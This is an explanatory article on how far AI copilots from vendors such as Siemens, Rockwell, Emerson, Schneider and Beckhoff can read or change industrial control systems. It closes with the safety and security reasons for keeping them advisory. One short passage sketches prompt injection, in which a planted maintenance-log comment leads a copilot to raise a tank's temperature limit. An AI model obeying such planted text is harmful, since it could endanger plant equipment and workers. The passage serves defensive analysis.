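# Advisory-Only Limits and Write Access for AI Copilots in Industrial Control Systems

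## How plants are controlled and what a copilot could change

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, computers, valves and motors that keep a physical process, such as a boiler, a bottling line or a water works, running as intended. The makers of these systems have recently begun to sell copilots for them. A copilot is an assistant, built on a large language model, that helps plant operators or control engineers by answering questions about the process, drafting control code or suggesting why a pump keeps tripping. Most copilots are advisory-only, meaning they can read data and produce answers or drafts but cannot change anything in the control system. Others have write access, the technical ability to change a value, a configuration or a program there. The effect of such a change, and how soon it would occur, depends on which part of the plant it touches.

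### From the tank to the business network

A steam coil heats a tank of liquid that has to stay at 70 °C. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller, the industrial computer that runs the control program. In a small installation this is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC); in a refinery or a power station it is more likely to be one node of a distributed control system (DCS). The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, or target temperature, calculates how far the steam valve should open, and sends that value to the valve. The steam warms the tank, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes. "Operational technology" means computers that monitor or drive physical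 equipment.

This is a closed loop, because the result of the controller's last action feeds into its next one. In an open loop, the valve would follow fixed settings regardless of the temperature. In manual mode, a person positions the valve.

The usual calculation inside the controller has three terms. If e is the error (setpoint minus measured temperature), the valve opening u is

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

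The first term responds to the present error. With Kp at 4 per cent per degree, a tank that is 5 degrees too cold gets 20 percentage points more valve opening. The second term grows while an error persists, which removes the small offset the first term would leave. The third responds to how fast the error is changing. Kp, Ki and Kd are the tuning parameters. Setting Kp too high makes the valve and the temperature swing back and forth, while setting it too low makes the tank slow to recover from a cold delivery.

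Loops can also be nested. The temperature controller may supply the setpoint for a second loop that controls steam flow, rather than moving the valve itself, so a change to the outer loop also affects the inner one.

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model, a scheme from the 1990s, to sort a plant's equipment and networks into levels. A version with levels 0 to 5 appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with eight partner agencies in December 2025. The tank's sensor and valve sit at level 0 and its controller at level 1. Level 2 holds the supervisory software for that part of the plant and the operator's screen, which shows the temperature and accepts a new setpoint. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, the database that stores time-stamped process values.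 Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where planners and accountants work.

Engineers write control programs on an engineering workstation and send them from there to controllers. In NIST's example of a PLC installation, the workstation is on the same local network as the controller and the historian. Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, separate from this equipment, that brings the process to a safe state when the normal controls fail to keep it within limits.

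CISA and its partners say that AI at levels 0 to 3 is mostly predictive models, such as one that spots a failing bearing, and that language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. This fits a copilot that summarises production reports, but it is less accurate for one that works inside the engineering software, which is used to program the machines at level 1.

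### Kinds of change and when they act

The table lists the main things that a person, or a copilot with write access, could change around the heated tank. Products differ, so the last column gives the usual case.

| Change | Effect on the heated tank | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | The controller steers towards a new temperature, say 80 °C | At once |
| Output in manual mode | The valve goes to a chosen opening and stays there, however hot the tank gets | At once |
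| Tuning parameter | The valve responds more or less strongly to the same error | At once |
| Alarm limit | The operator gets a warning earlier, later or never; the temperature itself does not move | At once for a simple limit; after a download if the alarm logic is part of the program |
| Recipe | A batch gets different quantities, temperatures or steps | Usually with the next batch |
| Device configuration | The sensor reports on a different scale, or the controller expects different hardware | At once if written straight to the sensor; usually after a full download if it concerns the controller's hardware settings |
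| Control program | The rule that connects temperature to valve changes | After a download or an online edit |

In Emerson's DeltaV, a DCS, an engineer with the right privileges can change a running control module, such as the one for the tank, without writing a new program. According to the data sheet *Control Studio On-Line* (2017), the engineer can alter the module's parameters, stop it, step through it one block at a time, or force an input, which means replacing the sensor's signal with a typed-in value. Forcing is useful when, for example, a transmitter is faulty. But if someone forces the temperature input to 70 °C and forgets about it, the controller detects no error to correct, and the real tank can go on heating.

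Changing an alarm limit can be dangerous even though nothing physical moves, because an operator who gets no warning does not intervene. NIST lists unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds, along with unauthorised commands, among the incidents that could damage equipment or endanger life.

These changes are awkward to rank by risk. Changing a single number on a screen looks like the smallest change, but it reaches the process fastest. Rewriting the control program can do far more, but the new program normally passes through several steps first, and someone could notice a mistake at each one.

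### The project file and the running controller

Those steps exist because engineers edit a project file on a workstation while the controller runs its own copy of the program. A download transfers the program from the computer to the controller, and an upload goes the other way. Offline edits to the project file don't affect the tank until an engineer downloads them, and the effect can then be abrupt. Rockwell Automation's *Download*, a help page for one of the most widely used families of PLC, requires the engineer to put the controller into Program mode first. In that mode the controller does not execute its logic or control its outputs, so nothing regulates the temperature.

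Stopping a process to correct one line of code is expensive, so manufacturers let engineers change a program while it runs. Schneider Electric's *Online Change* describes a method that sends only the modified parts of the program to the controller, which keeps running and keeps its current state. Changes to the task configuration, the list of connected devices and, by default, device parameters require a full download instead. Changing which physical input feeds which variable does not, so an engineer could point the tank's temperature loop at a different sensor while the plant runs. The company tells users to test such changes away from production first and warns that failure to do so can result in death or serious injury. An online change also does not automatically become part of the program that the controller loads at start-up, so the old version may return after the next power cut.

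Siemens' *Program Edit In Run Mode* (2015), the manual for a small controller, warns that changes downloaded to a running PLC "immediately affect process operation" and that "You have no margin for error". Rockwell's software has intermediate stages. Rockwell Automation's *Edit a Safety Application* describes a pending edit as one that exists only on the workstation. Once the engineer accepts it, it becomes a test edit, and the controller executes the new logic while keeping the original in memory. Rockwell Automation's *Finalize All Edits in a Program* describes a further command that accepts and assembles every outstanding edit. If the controller is in Run mode, it starts executing the new logic immediately, and nobody can undo the operation. "The copilot edits the program" could refer to any of these stages, so the edit might have no effect on the tank or affect it immediately.

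MITRE's *Program Download* (2020), an entry in the non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques last updated in October 2026, notes that intruders may also prefer an online edit to a full download, to avoid disrupting the process. The entry describes a 2026 campaign against water utilities in which the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers used the manufacturers' own commercial programming software, from Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens, to delete program logic and manipulate alarms and operator screens. The account doesn't mention a language model, but it shows what ordinary engineering tools can do to a plant when the wrong party connects them to a controller.

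The two copies of a program also diverge over time. Rockwell Automation's *Correlate a project with a controller* cautions that downloading an older project file overwrites changes an engineer has since made online. In the Emerson forum thread *Switchover during Total CTRL Download*, a user quotes the DeltaV manual as saying that a total download will generally replace the parameter values in the controller with those in the configuration database. This could erase an operator's retuning of the tank loop. A copilot with access only to the project file may therefore be working from outdated logic and values, and downloading even a good draft may restore old values to the controller.

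### Chat assistants, agents and tool calls

A copilot's large language model generates responses to requests in ordinary language. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build some randomness into this process, so the same request can produce different responses. By contrast, when a PLC's code calls for a valve to close, "the valve closes, every time," as Dan Malyszko of the engineering firm Malisko puts it in Automation World's *Designing Workflows that Link the PLC, Unified Namespaces and AI* (2025).

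A simple chat assistant returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling software tools until a task is done. If asked why the tank runs cold, an agent might fetch a week of temperatures from the historian, find that the steam valve has been fully open since Tuesday, and look up the maintenance log for the steam line before replying.

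Each of those steps is a tool call. A language model by itself only produces text. To make a tool call, the model writes text in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs, such as a function for reading a value and the label of the tank's temperature sensor. Ordinary software outside the model recognises the format, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model also needs a description of the available functions, which MCP (the Model Context Protocol, an open standard) provides in a uniform way.

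A copilot can therefore heat the tank only if its list of functions includes one that writes the setpoint and the account that function runs under has permission to write. It does not matter whether the copilot is an agent. An agent is advisory-only if all its functions only read, and even a plain chat assistant stops being advisory-only once it has one function that writes.

### Reading, drafting and writing

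A copilot that only reads can report that a tank has been four degrees too cold since Tuesday. It changes nothing, though a wrong answer may still lead the operator to make a bad decision. A copilot that drafts also proposes a fix, such as a higher Kp or a new block of code, but a person enters the number or imports the code. A copilot that writes makes the change itself. Malyszko recommends the drafting arrangement, in which the AI observes and suggests, and human operators validate its suggestions before they reach the PLC.

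Write access can mean permission to change the project file or the live controller. In April 2026 Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent, which connects to TIA Portal, the company's engineering software. The agent splits a task into steps, carries them out, checks the output against the project's requirements and repeats until the work is ready for an engineer to review. The company presented it as a shift from AI that makes suggestions to AI that completes work. In June Siemens added functions under the slogan "Industrial AI that acts, not just advises". The agent can now read electrical design files, add the devices it finds to a TIA Portal project and configure their connections. It can also generate a whole project from a plain-language description of the machine.

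This is write access, and more of it than a tool for suggesting code would have. But in both announcements the agent writes to the engineering project, and neither describes it downloading the result to a controller. Such an agent's changes don't affect the tank until the engineer downloads them. How much protection that step gives depends on how closely the engineer checks the project first, since a download transfers the agent's mistakes along with everything else.

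Labels such as "assistant", "copilot" and "agent" are a poor guide to a product's access. One has to ask what it can read (an exported copy of the historian's data, or the controller itself) and what it can change (nothing, a project file, one setpoint, or the whole program). One also has to ask who approves changes, whether that person approves each one or a whole class in advance, and what enforces the limit. The advice from CISA and its partners to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop" concerns approval, not enforcement. A copilot whose instructions forbid it to change the tank's setpoint still has write access if its account on the control network allows the change.

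## What current copilots are allowed to do

Siemens, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, Emerson and Beckhoff, a German maker of PC-based controllers, all offer copilots, and none of them describes one that changes a running process without a person's approval. The products still differ a good deal. One Emerson assistant only looks things up in manuals, while a Siemens agent rewrites control programs, adds hardware and sets drive parameters in an engineering project. (The comparison leaves out Honeywell, ABB, Yokogawa and AVEVA.)

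Vendors' manuals and press releases are good evidence of what a product does, but poor evidence that it lacks a function they don't mention. If a feature list has no download function, the product may not have one, or the vendor may have left it out.

### Documents and files only

The most restricted product is an assistant for Emerson's DeltaV control system. Emerson's *DeltaV Agent.Connect* (2026) describes version 1.0, which answers questions from the company's data sheets, technical documentation and support articles, and cites an Emerson source for every answer. An engineer could ask it how to force an input on the heated tank's control module and get the procedure, but couldn't get the tank's temperature from it, because version 1.0 doesn't use process data. The application runs in the DeltaV Edge Environment, which holds that data, while the model runs in Emerson's cloud. Emerson plans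 to let later releases reason about process data, so the assistant will probably no longer be limited to documents by its third version.

Rockwell Automation's copilot for FactoryTalk Design Studio, a cloud-based program for writing controller code, has different permissions depending on the customer's licence. According to the online manual, *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, customers with the Basic licence can use it to query help pages, release notes and error codes. Customers with the Core licence can also have it search and edit their projects, once someone has enabled a setting called Project Access.

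A third arrangement lets the model read the customer's code but not change it. Copia, which makes version-control software for control programs, has a chat assistant that explains and documents Siemens projects and writes example code. Users cannot export that code, so they have to recreate it by hand in the engineering software, which is tedious but makes them go through it line by line.

### Live plant data, without writing

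Emerson's other control platform, Ovation, runs power stations and water works. In July 2025 Emerson introduced the Ovation Virtual Advisor, a chat assistant that uses local models trained in advance on information from Emerson and the customer (Emerson, 2025). When something goes wrong, it summarizes possible causes for the operator and recommends ways to mitigate the problem. Emerson's data sheet, *Ovation Virtual Advisor*, also lists a function to "input and track operator actions related to the issue", which means the operator takes the action and the software records it.

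A year later Emerson (2026) announced five Ovation AI Agents, due that autumn. Unlike the Virtual Advisor, which answers questions, the agents monitor the plant continuously and raise issues unprompted.

A steam turbine starts up in a fixed series of steps, and the control system will not begin a step until certain conditions, called permissives, are met, such as lubricating oil being at pressure. When the sequence stalls, an operator has to find the unmet condition, often by tracing logic diagrams. The Sequence Assistant Agent follows the steps and their timing, identifies the blocking condition and recommends what to check next. Emerson reports that in an early deployment the agent found a failed permissive in seconds, where a manual search would have taken hours. The company names no plant and gives no error rate, so the example shows that the agent can work but gives little indication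 of how often it does.

The Alarm Insight Agent ranks and summarises alarms when hundreds arrive at once. Its ranking affects which alarms an operator deals with first, though it doesn't change any alarm limits. The Predictive Maintenance Agent looks for early signs of wear, and the Root Cause Agent correlates alarms, shutdowns and equipment conditions to explain a fault. The last of the five, the Loop Performance Monitor Agent, finds control loops that oscillate or are poorly tuned. If the tank's temperature kept swinging, it might recommend a lower Kp. Emerson says engineers review such recommendations.

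Emerson also describes the agents as "taking action with human approval". This could mean that the operator presses "approve" and the agent then writes the value. It could equally mean that the agent recommends an action and the operator carries it out. Only the first reading would require the agent to have an account with permission to write on the control network.

The rest of Emerson's material favours the second reading. Every function in the announcement involves only monitoring, analysing, alerting or recommending, and the company adds that every recommendation goes through human operators. *Meet the Ovation Sequence Assistant Agent* (2026), a more detailed Emerson flyer, uses the verbs "monitors", "detects", "identifies" and "recommends". Neither document names a value that an agent can write or describes an approval screen. On the evidence so far, the five agents therefore belong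 with the read-only products. That may soon change, because Emerson plans another 28 agents, some for optimisation and for instrumentation and control.

According to the flyer, the Sequence Assistant requires the Virtual Advisor and runs on graphics processors at the customer's site, inside Ovation's closed network. Of the models discussed here, it has the closest view of the live process and is one of the few that don't rely on a cloud service.

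### Edits to the engineering project

Engineering copilots now commonly have write access to the project file, and Siemens is the clearest example. Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot*, an automation trainer's guide to an earlier product, describes code that engineers could paste into TIA Portal, adapt, compile and download after reviewing it. Isoketo, a Siemens analyst, showed in a webinar that by January 2026 Siemens's copilot could also configure devices from a spreadsheet and create project structures (*Engineering Copilot TIA*, 2026).

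The Eigen Engineering Agent, on general sale since spring 2026, goes further. According to Siemens, it generates and adapts control code, fixes compile errors, changes properties across many objects in bulk, scripts operator screens and sets up networks. It can also read and write the parameters of single-axis drives, the devices that regulate a motor's speed and torque. Siemens illustrates this function with a chart of torque limits for every drive of one model in a project.

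Eigen appears to work only in the engineering project and not to download its work to a controller, although Siemens describes no block that would prevent a download. Siemens' list of capabilities contains no download function. Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent* covers sixteen areas of work, from tracing signals to translating screen texts, but not downloading, and its most demanding test ends with the agent compiling the project. Siemens' list does not specify whether Eigen changes drive parameters in the project or in the drive itself, which an engineer can do when the workstation is connected.

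On 25 November 2026, Siemens extended its Eigen agent to PCS 7, its distributed control system for chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. Siemens stated that the agent works in the engineering environment, "separate from the running plant". Engineers decide what moves to production, using their existing test and approval procedures.

The work there is mostly bulk configuration. The configuration data for a new plant starts in spreadsheets that list thousands of sensors, valves and pumps, with settings and alarm limits for each, and engineers have been copying it into the control system largely by hand. Eigen picks a template for each device, creates the control module and fills in the parameters. Before an engineer applies the result, the agent compares it with the engineering data and the customer's standards. This should catch the copying errors that are common in such work.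 A wrong alarm limit in the original spreadsheet would probably pass, because the agent checks against that spreadsheet.

According to Antomatix, Siemens warns that it cannot guarantee Eigen's code is completely correct in syntax or meaning, and that engineers must check it. Eigen's own validation does not remove that need, because the same agent writes and checks the code.

To test this, the Antomatix trainer built a small conveyor project with a hidden fault (the motor would run only if the start and stop signals were both on). He told the agent, Eigen, that the motor would not start and asked it to find the cause but "not change anything yet". He gave it permission to edit after the diagnosis, so only a sentence in the prompt made Eigen advisory-only during the first half of the test. The earlier Siemens copilot had a firmer limit. MTDCNC's *Siemens Engineering Copilot TIA brings autonomous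 AI powered automation* reports that engineers could disable specific capabilities.

With Project Access on, Rockwell's Design Studio copilot can create programs and routines, rename tags throughout a routine, allocate programs to controllers and schedule them. Allocating a program only assigns it to a controller within the project, and the manual lists no prompt that starts a download. The copilot can explain safety-related code but not modify it. The manual describes no step where an engineer approves an edit before the copilot makes it, but there is an undo command.

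The same manual warns that the copilot's information can become outdated. The copilot works from its own representation of the project, so an engineer who edits the project by hand must then send an update command or risk inaccurate answers and failed requests. The project file can already differ from what the controller is running, and the copilot's representation can fall behind both.

Rockwell's next product, FactoryTalk Conductor, which it announced in October 2026, connects agents to several engineering programs so that one request can run through all of them. According to *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026), these will be Studio 5000 Logix Designer, Logix Echo, Emulate3D and FactoryTalk Optix at launch. Logix Echo emulates a controller and Emulate3D simulates a machine, so an agent could write code and test it without touching equipment. But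 engineers also use Logix Designer to download programs to real controllers and to edit those programs while they run. Rockwell has not stated whether Conductor's agents will have those functions or only the ones that edit a project.

In early December, Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated a Conductor agent that writes PLC code on an industrial computer at the plant. The agent starts with no access and receives only the access an approved task requires. Separate software called OpenShell enforces this rule. Rockwell doesn't specify who approves the task, or whether "task" means one edit or a week's work. Customers should be able to buy Conductor in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026).

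Schneider Electric's copilot works inside EcoStruxure Automation Expert, the company's engineering platform. It generates PLC code from the company's libraries, maps how an existing program works and writes test cases. Schneider Electric leaves review, validation and deployment to human experts. Their corrections go back into the repository to improve later output, so a reviewer who approves a faulty block may affect more than one project. The company does not specify whether the copilot inserts generated code into the project directly or a person must insert it.

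Beckhoff's TwinCAT CoAgent for Engineering writes code, configures input and output modules, and turns a sketch into an operator screen. Beckhoff promises in *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* (2026) that engineers review and approve every result before it is applied. Customers choose the model and can run one locally at a site with no outside connection.

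### Commands to a running machine

One product in the group, TwinCAT CoAgent for Operations, may go beyond reading and drafting on live equipment. It puts a chat window on the operator's screen and reads the controller's variables while the machine runs. It forms hypotheses about a fault, tests them against operating data and gives troubleshooting instructions. This resembles the Ovation agents, but Beckhoff's *AI for the entire automation process* adds that the assistant provides "specific recommendations for action, diagnostics, or direct system commands".

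If the assistant sends such commands itself, it has write access to a running controller, subject to an approval gate, a step at which a named person must accept a proposed change before it takes effect. Beckhoff says that the responsible specialists review, confirm and approve all results "for execution", which fits this reading, since a recommendation alone would not be executed. But the assistant may instead only display a command for the technician to enter. Beckhoff does not list the commands, say what the specialist sees before approving, or explain what would stop an unapproved command.

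The release status is unclear too. Beckhoff's announcement *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations* presents the module as usable now, and the product page lists it as new, but the company's American branch was still calling it an "upcoming feature extension" in June 2026. A buyer would want to check the manual, and preferably try the module on a test machine, before deciding whether it only advises operators or can also operate the controls.

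### The products compared

| Product | Where it runs | What it reads | What it can change | Who approves | Can it reach a running controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson DeltaV Agent.Connect 1.0 | DeltaV Edge; model in Emerson's cloud | Emerson's documentation | Nothing | Not applicable | No such function listed |
| Emerson Ovation Virtual Advisor | Ovation platform; local models | Emerson and customer information, plant conditions | Nothing listed; it recommends | Operator decides | Reads plant conditions; no write function listed |
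| Emerson Ovation AI Agents | Ovation platform; Sequence Assistant on site in a closed network | Live alarms, sequences, loops and equipment conditions | Nothing listed; "action" undefined | Operator | Reads live data; writing not stated |
| Siemens Eigen, TIA Portal | Engineering workstation and Siemens' cloud | Project, uploaded documents, electrical designs | Code, screens, hardware, networks, drive parameters | Engineer reviews | No download function listed; drive access unclear |
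| Siemens Eigen, PCS 7 | Engineering environment; model's location not stated | Project, engineering lists | Control charts, modules, parameters such as alarm limits | Engineer, before applying | No, according to Siemens |
| Rockwell Design Studio Copilot | Cloud | Help pages; with Core licence, the project | With Core licence: programs, routines, tags, allocation | Prior approval not stated; undo available | No download function listed |
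| Rockwell FactoryTalk Conductor (sale expected early 2027) | Rockwell's cloud or the customer's own models | Data from connected engineering tools | PLC code; full range not stated | "Approved task"; approver not stated | Not stated |
| Schneider PLC code copilot | Automation Expert; model's location not stated | Existing applications, Schneider's libraries | Code and tests; direct project edits not stated | Human experts | Not stated |
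| Beckhoff CoAgent for Engineering | Engineering workstation; cloud or local model | Project, Beckhoff's documentation | Code, module configuration, screens | Engineer, before each result is applied | Not stated |
| Beckhoff CoAgent for Operations | Operator's screen; cloud or local model | Live variables, logs, performance figures | Possibly "direct system commands" | Responsible specialist | Reads it; writing unclear |

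Only one entry in the last column is a plain "no". Vendors are much more willing to promise that a human stays in control than to state which functions the software lacks. But human control is a working practice at the customer's site, which the vendor cannot guarantee.

The approval column doesn't show when approval happens. With Beckhoff's copilot, engineers approve a result before it enters the project, whereas Rockwell's copilot can make the edit first and undo it on request. If the copilot changes the tank's temperature routine and nobody reviews it, a colleague who corrects the wording of an alarm a week later and downloads the project may also send the unreviewed routine to the controller. Approval before the edit prevents this, but approval afterwards does so only if somebody keeps track of which edits still need review.

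Customers are also concentrated in project editing. Siemens says that Eigen's paid licences more than tripled between July and October 2026 and that customers in over 30 countries use it, but does not give the number of licences.

### What "autonomous" refers to

Several vendors describe these products in language that suggests more control over machinery than the products have. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* describes Eigen as AI that "stops advising and starts doing" and that "acts in the physical world". Its examples are writing code, importing device lists and converting old screen scripts, all of which take place in a project file.

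Control engineers might misread two terms that Rockwell uses, "closed-loop" and "offline". Rockwell Automation's *AI orchestrated factory design at Hannover Messe* promotes "autonomous AI agents with closed-loop digital twin validation". Unlike the heated tank's loop, this one runs through a digital twin, a software model of the machine that the agent can crash repeatedly without damaging equipment. An offline edit is usually one that has not reached the controller, but when Rockwell calls its December demonstration "fully offline", it means that no data goes to an outside cloud. An agent could be offline in Rockwell's sense and still be connected to the controller.

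Emerson's agents "work autonomously in the background", meaning they start analysing without a prompt. Schneider says its copilot is "not autonomous AI coding", although it generates and tests code much as competing products do.

### Extensions that move the line

The table describes products as the vendors supply them. Beckhoff's and Rockwell's customers can also build their own agents, and Emerson is preparing an Agent Builder for Ovation. Beckhoff's copilot uses MCP, so customers can connect it to a company database or another system. Beckhoff says specialists keep full control over custom agents too, but in practice that depends on what the customer connects.

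Outside connectors can bypass the vendor's copilot. CODESYS, whose programming software works with controllers from many manufacturers, offers an MCP server that lets a general-purpose model read and modify project code and use the compiler's error messages, which is roughly what the engineering copilots above can do. *TiaCommander MCP* connects models such as Claude to TIA Portal through Siemens' own programming interface. It offers 230 actions, and its published functions include deployment as well as programming and hardware configuration.

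The *WAGO PLC MCP server* bypasses the engineering project and connects directly to the controllers. Its 13 tools let a model read and write device parameters and run methods on the device. It gives no access to the values that the control program exchanges with sensors and valves, so a model could not use it to open the tank's steam valve, but it could change the settings of the controller that operates the valve. A plant that has bought only advisory copilots may therefore still have a model with write access if an engineer has installed a connector like this on a workstation.

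## Reasons for keeping copilots advisory

Language models can already change settings on a controller, as WAGO's connector shows, but vendors and government agencies give reasons for keeping copilots advisory. Models invent answers, vary from one run to the next and can respond too slowly. A copilot with write access gives attackers another way into the plant, and it is unclear who is responsible for its mistakes or how to certify it. Operators may also forget how to run the plant by hand. Some of these problems would arise with any software that changes settings on its own, and some arise even when a copilot only gives advice.

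### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine government agencies set out most of these reasons in guidance published on 3 December 2025. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote it in collaboration with the NSA, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal duties.

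The oil company BP is the only plant owner the agencies thank by name, though they also thank unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. The other named contributors (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) sell networking or security products. The acknowledgements include no union or insurer. They don't show who argued for which passage, so the text is not evidence of BP's position on write access.

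The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn about it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the plant at all, and examine the business case, the data, the vendor's role and the difficulty of integration.
3. Establish governance and assurance, meaning clear responsibilities, testing and compliance with regulations.
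4. Embed "safety and security practices" in AI and in the systems that use it. The chapter on this principle calls them "oversight and failsafe practices" instead, and covers monitoring, human involvement and ways to fall back on conventional controls.

In a table of risks, the agencies write that because AI can fabricate plausible but false answers, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, where "safety" means physical safety. The warning is about decisions rather than write access. If an operator lets a copilot decide whether a tank is safe to open, the copilot is making a safety decision even if it has no write access. A copilot that moves the tank's setpoint by half a degree has write access but may not be making a safety decision.

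The agencies also advise owners to limit, though not forbid, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. For AI that is "actively updating control logic", they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person can intervene. They warn that with active systems a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The guidance therefore favours advisory use without making it a general rule. The NSA's press release (2025) recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions", which leaves each plant to decide which decisions are critical.

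The worked example in the guidance is an advisory system. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and would judge it by whether downtime falls by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The stated risk is that the company replaces equipment too early, a much milder failure than an overheated tank. The agencies seem to think a plant could sensibly begin with this kind of project, but they want owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job.

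### The vendors' case

Todd Walden, a technical specialist at Emerson, writes in the company's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) that taking control away from operators "introduces unnecessary risk". When something goes wrong, operators lose time searching through documentation, often without knowing the right search term. A copilot that answers plain questions removes much of that delay without changing the control logic. If faster lookup provides most of the benefit, write access adds risk for little gain.

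Figures from Schneider Electric support a similar argument for engineering. The company says that as much as 80 per cent of a machine's program stays the same from one project to the next, yet engineers spend most of their time deciphering existing code. A copilot could help them understand that code without changing anything. Schneider also reports that its copilot cuts development time by up to 30 to 50 per cent while human experts still review and deploy the code, an approach it calls "oversight over automation". It doesn't say how many projects the time savings are based on or how it measured them.

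Neither company compares its copilot with one that acts by itself, so the claim that write access would add little remains a judgement. It is most plausible in a control room with an operator on shift, and less so at an unstaffed pumping station at night, where there may be nobody to read the advice. Emerson calls fully autonomous operation "a longer-term goal", so its argument for advisory AI is about present use.

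### Invented and inconsistent answers

Write access makes an invented answer more dangerous because nobody has a chance to catch it before it takes effect. A copilot that made 200 setpoint changes a day and got 99.9 per cent of them right would still make a wrong one about every five days. Fixed limits would block a setpoint of 700 °C but might allow 78 °C on a tank that should be at 70 °C.

These figures are illustrative, and little evidence has been published on real error rates. CISA and its partners give no error rate for language models in plants. Schneider Electric says that early experiments with generic tools produced boilerplate code that didn't account for the hardware and was unusable in practice, but it doesn't describe the tests.

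Emerson's DeltaV vice president, Sean Saul, offers a reply to the reliability argument in *Agentic environment uses AI to accelerate decision-making*, an article in the trade magazine Control. He says that industry needs answers without fabrications "and we think we're succeeding", and he credits specialised sources such as live DeltaV data and the customer's own procedures. He gives no figures either. It would be useful to compare a copilot's error rate with that of the people who make the same changes now, since they also mistype setpoints and misread trends.

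Keeping a copilot advisory reduces this risk but does not remove it, because human review helps only if the reviewer can recognise the error. The agencies list unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and production halts as possible results of giving false information to decision makers.

Variation between runs also limits what testing can prove. A PLC's program is repeatable, so an engineer who has tested a case knows how the program will handle it next week. One success with a language model is weaker evidence. A model that fails 3 per cent of the time would pass 100 trials in a row about one time in 21, so a perfect score over 100 trials does not rule out a failure rate of that size.

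Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's answers, but the model may then give the same wrong answer every time, and a small change in the wording of a question can still change the reply.

Schneider's principle of "determinism over probability" is a strong argument against putting a model inside the control loop but a much weaker one against letting it write code. Once an engineer has tested the code and downloaded it, the PLC executes it in the same way on every cycle, even if chance played a large part in writing it, so it is consistent for Schneider to hold the principle and sell a code generator.

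### Delay

CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet a plant's timing requirements, which differ greatly between sectors and matter more when the AI takes part in control. A connection to a cloud service can add delay. Response time is a nearly decisive reason not to use current copilots in a loop that has to respond within milliseconds, because a model that takes several seconds to answer cannot replace the controller.

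But a copilot with write access doesn't have to replace the controller. It could change the heated tank's setpoint once an hour while the PLC keeps regulating the steam valve. A ten-second delay would hardly matter if the copilot checks the temperature again before it writes.

The agencies warn that an active system can make a problem worse before anyone sees it, which is a strong reason to require human approval. They also cite delay, but this is a weaker reason because a person usually takes longer to respond than a model. Delay is a good reason to keep language models out of fast control loops altogether.

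### New paths for attackers

A copilot needs connections to the plant's data and often to a model outside the plant, and an intruder may be able to use them too. CISA and its partners are particularly concerned about AI that introduces attack paths reachable from the internet. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so the AI has no standing access to the control network.

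Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an attacker could add a comment to a maintenance log instructing the copilot to raise a tank's temperature limit. A conventional program would treat the comment as data, but a language model receives both instructions and data as text and may follow the comment as an instruction. An advisory-only copilot would then give bad advice, whereas one with write access might let the attacker change the process without logging in to the control system.

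One reply is that attackers already have good tools, since the intruders at water utilities used ordinary programming software. This is a fair point about the connection, which would be a risk with any remote program that can write. It does not address prompt injection, which lets someone influence the plant just by getting a sentence into a document. Advisory copilots also carry a security risk. The agencies note that gathering a plant's operating data in one place can help an attacker plan a more precise attack.

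### Accountability and liability

"Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," CISA and its partners write. If a copilot overheats the tank, the model's developer, the maker of the control system, the integrator that connected them and the plant's owner may all blame one another. The agencies tell owners to define these roles in advance, to avoid confusion and liability after an incident. An operator who changed the setpoint can explain why, but the agencies warn that an AI system's decision can be hard to trace or explain, which complicates an audit.

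Conventional automation complicates this argument. The tank's controller moves the steam valve thousands of times without anybody approving each movement, and this works because people approved the design. The owner could treat a copilot the same way and make a named engineer responsible for what it may change. But the engineer would then be answering for behaviour that is much harder to predict than the controller's three-term formula.

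The advisory limit also suits vendors commercially, because they have a better argument for blaming the operator if the operator makes the final decision. This doesn't make the limit wrong, but an operator with ten seconds to accept a recommendation may be responsible for a decision they couldn't check.

### Loss of manual skill

CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They recommend training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. A more reliable copilot could make the loss of skills worse, because operators would get less practice and would take over only in rare and difficult cases.

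Advisory copilots can also erode operators' skills. An operator who asks for a diagnosis every time a tank runs cold may forget how to find the cause, even while entering every setpoint by hand. Regular practice probably does more to preserve these skills than denying the copilot write access.

Vendors expect the opposite effect. Emerson says its tools help operators improve their skills, and Schneider presents its copilot as a way to pass on knowledge as veteran engineers retire. Both effects could occur in different people, since a newcomer may learn from explanations that an expert would use as a substitute for thinking. Neither the agencies nor the two vendors offer measurements of skill. General research on over-reliance provides better evidence of how people respond to automated advice.

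### Certifying a model

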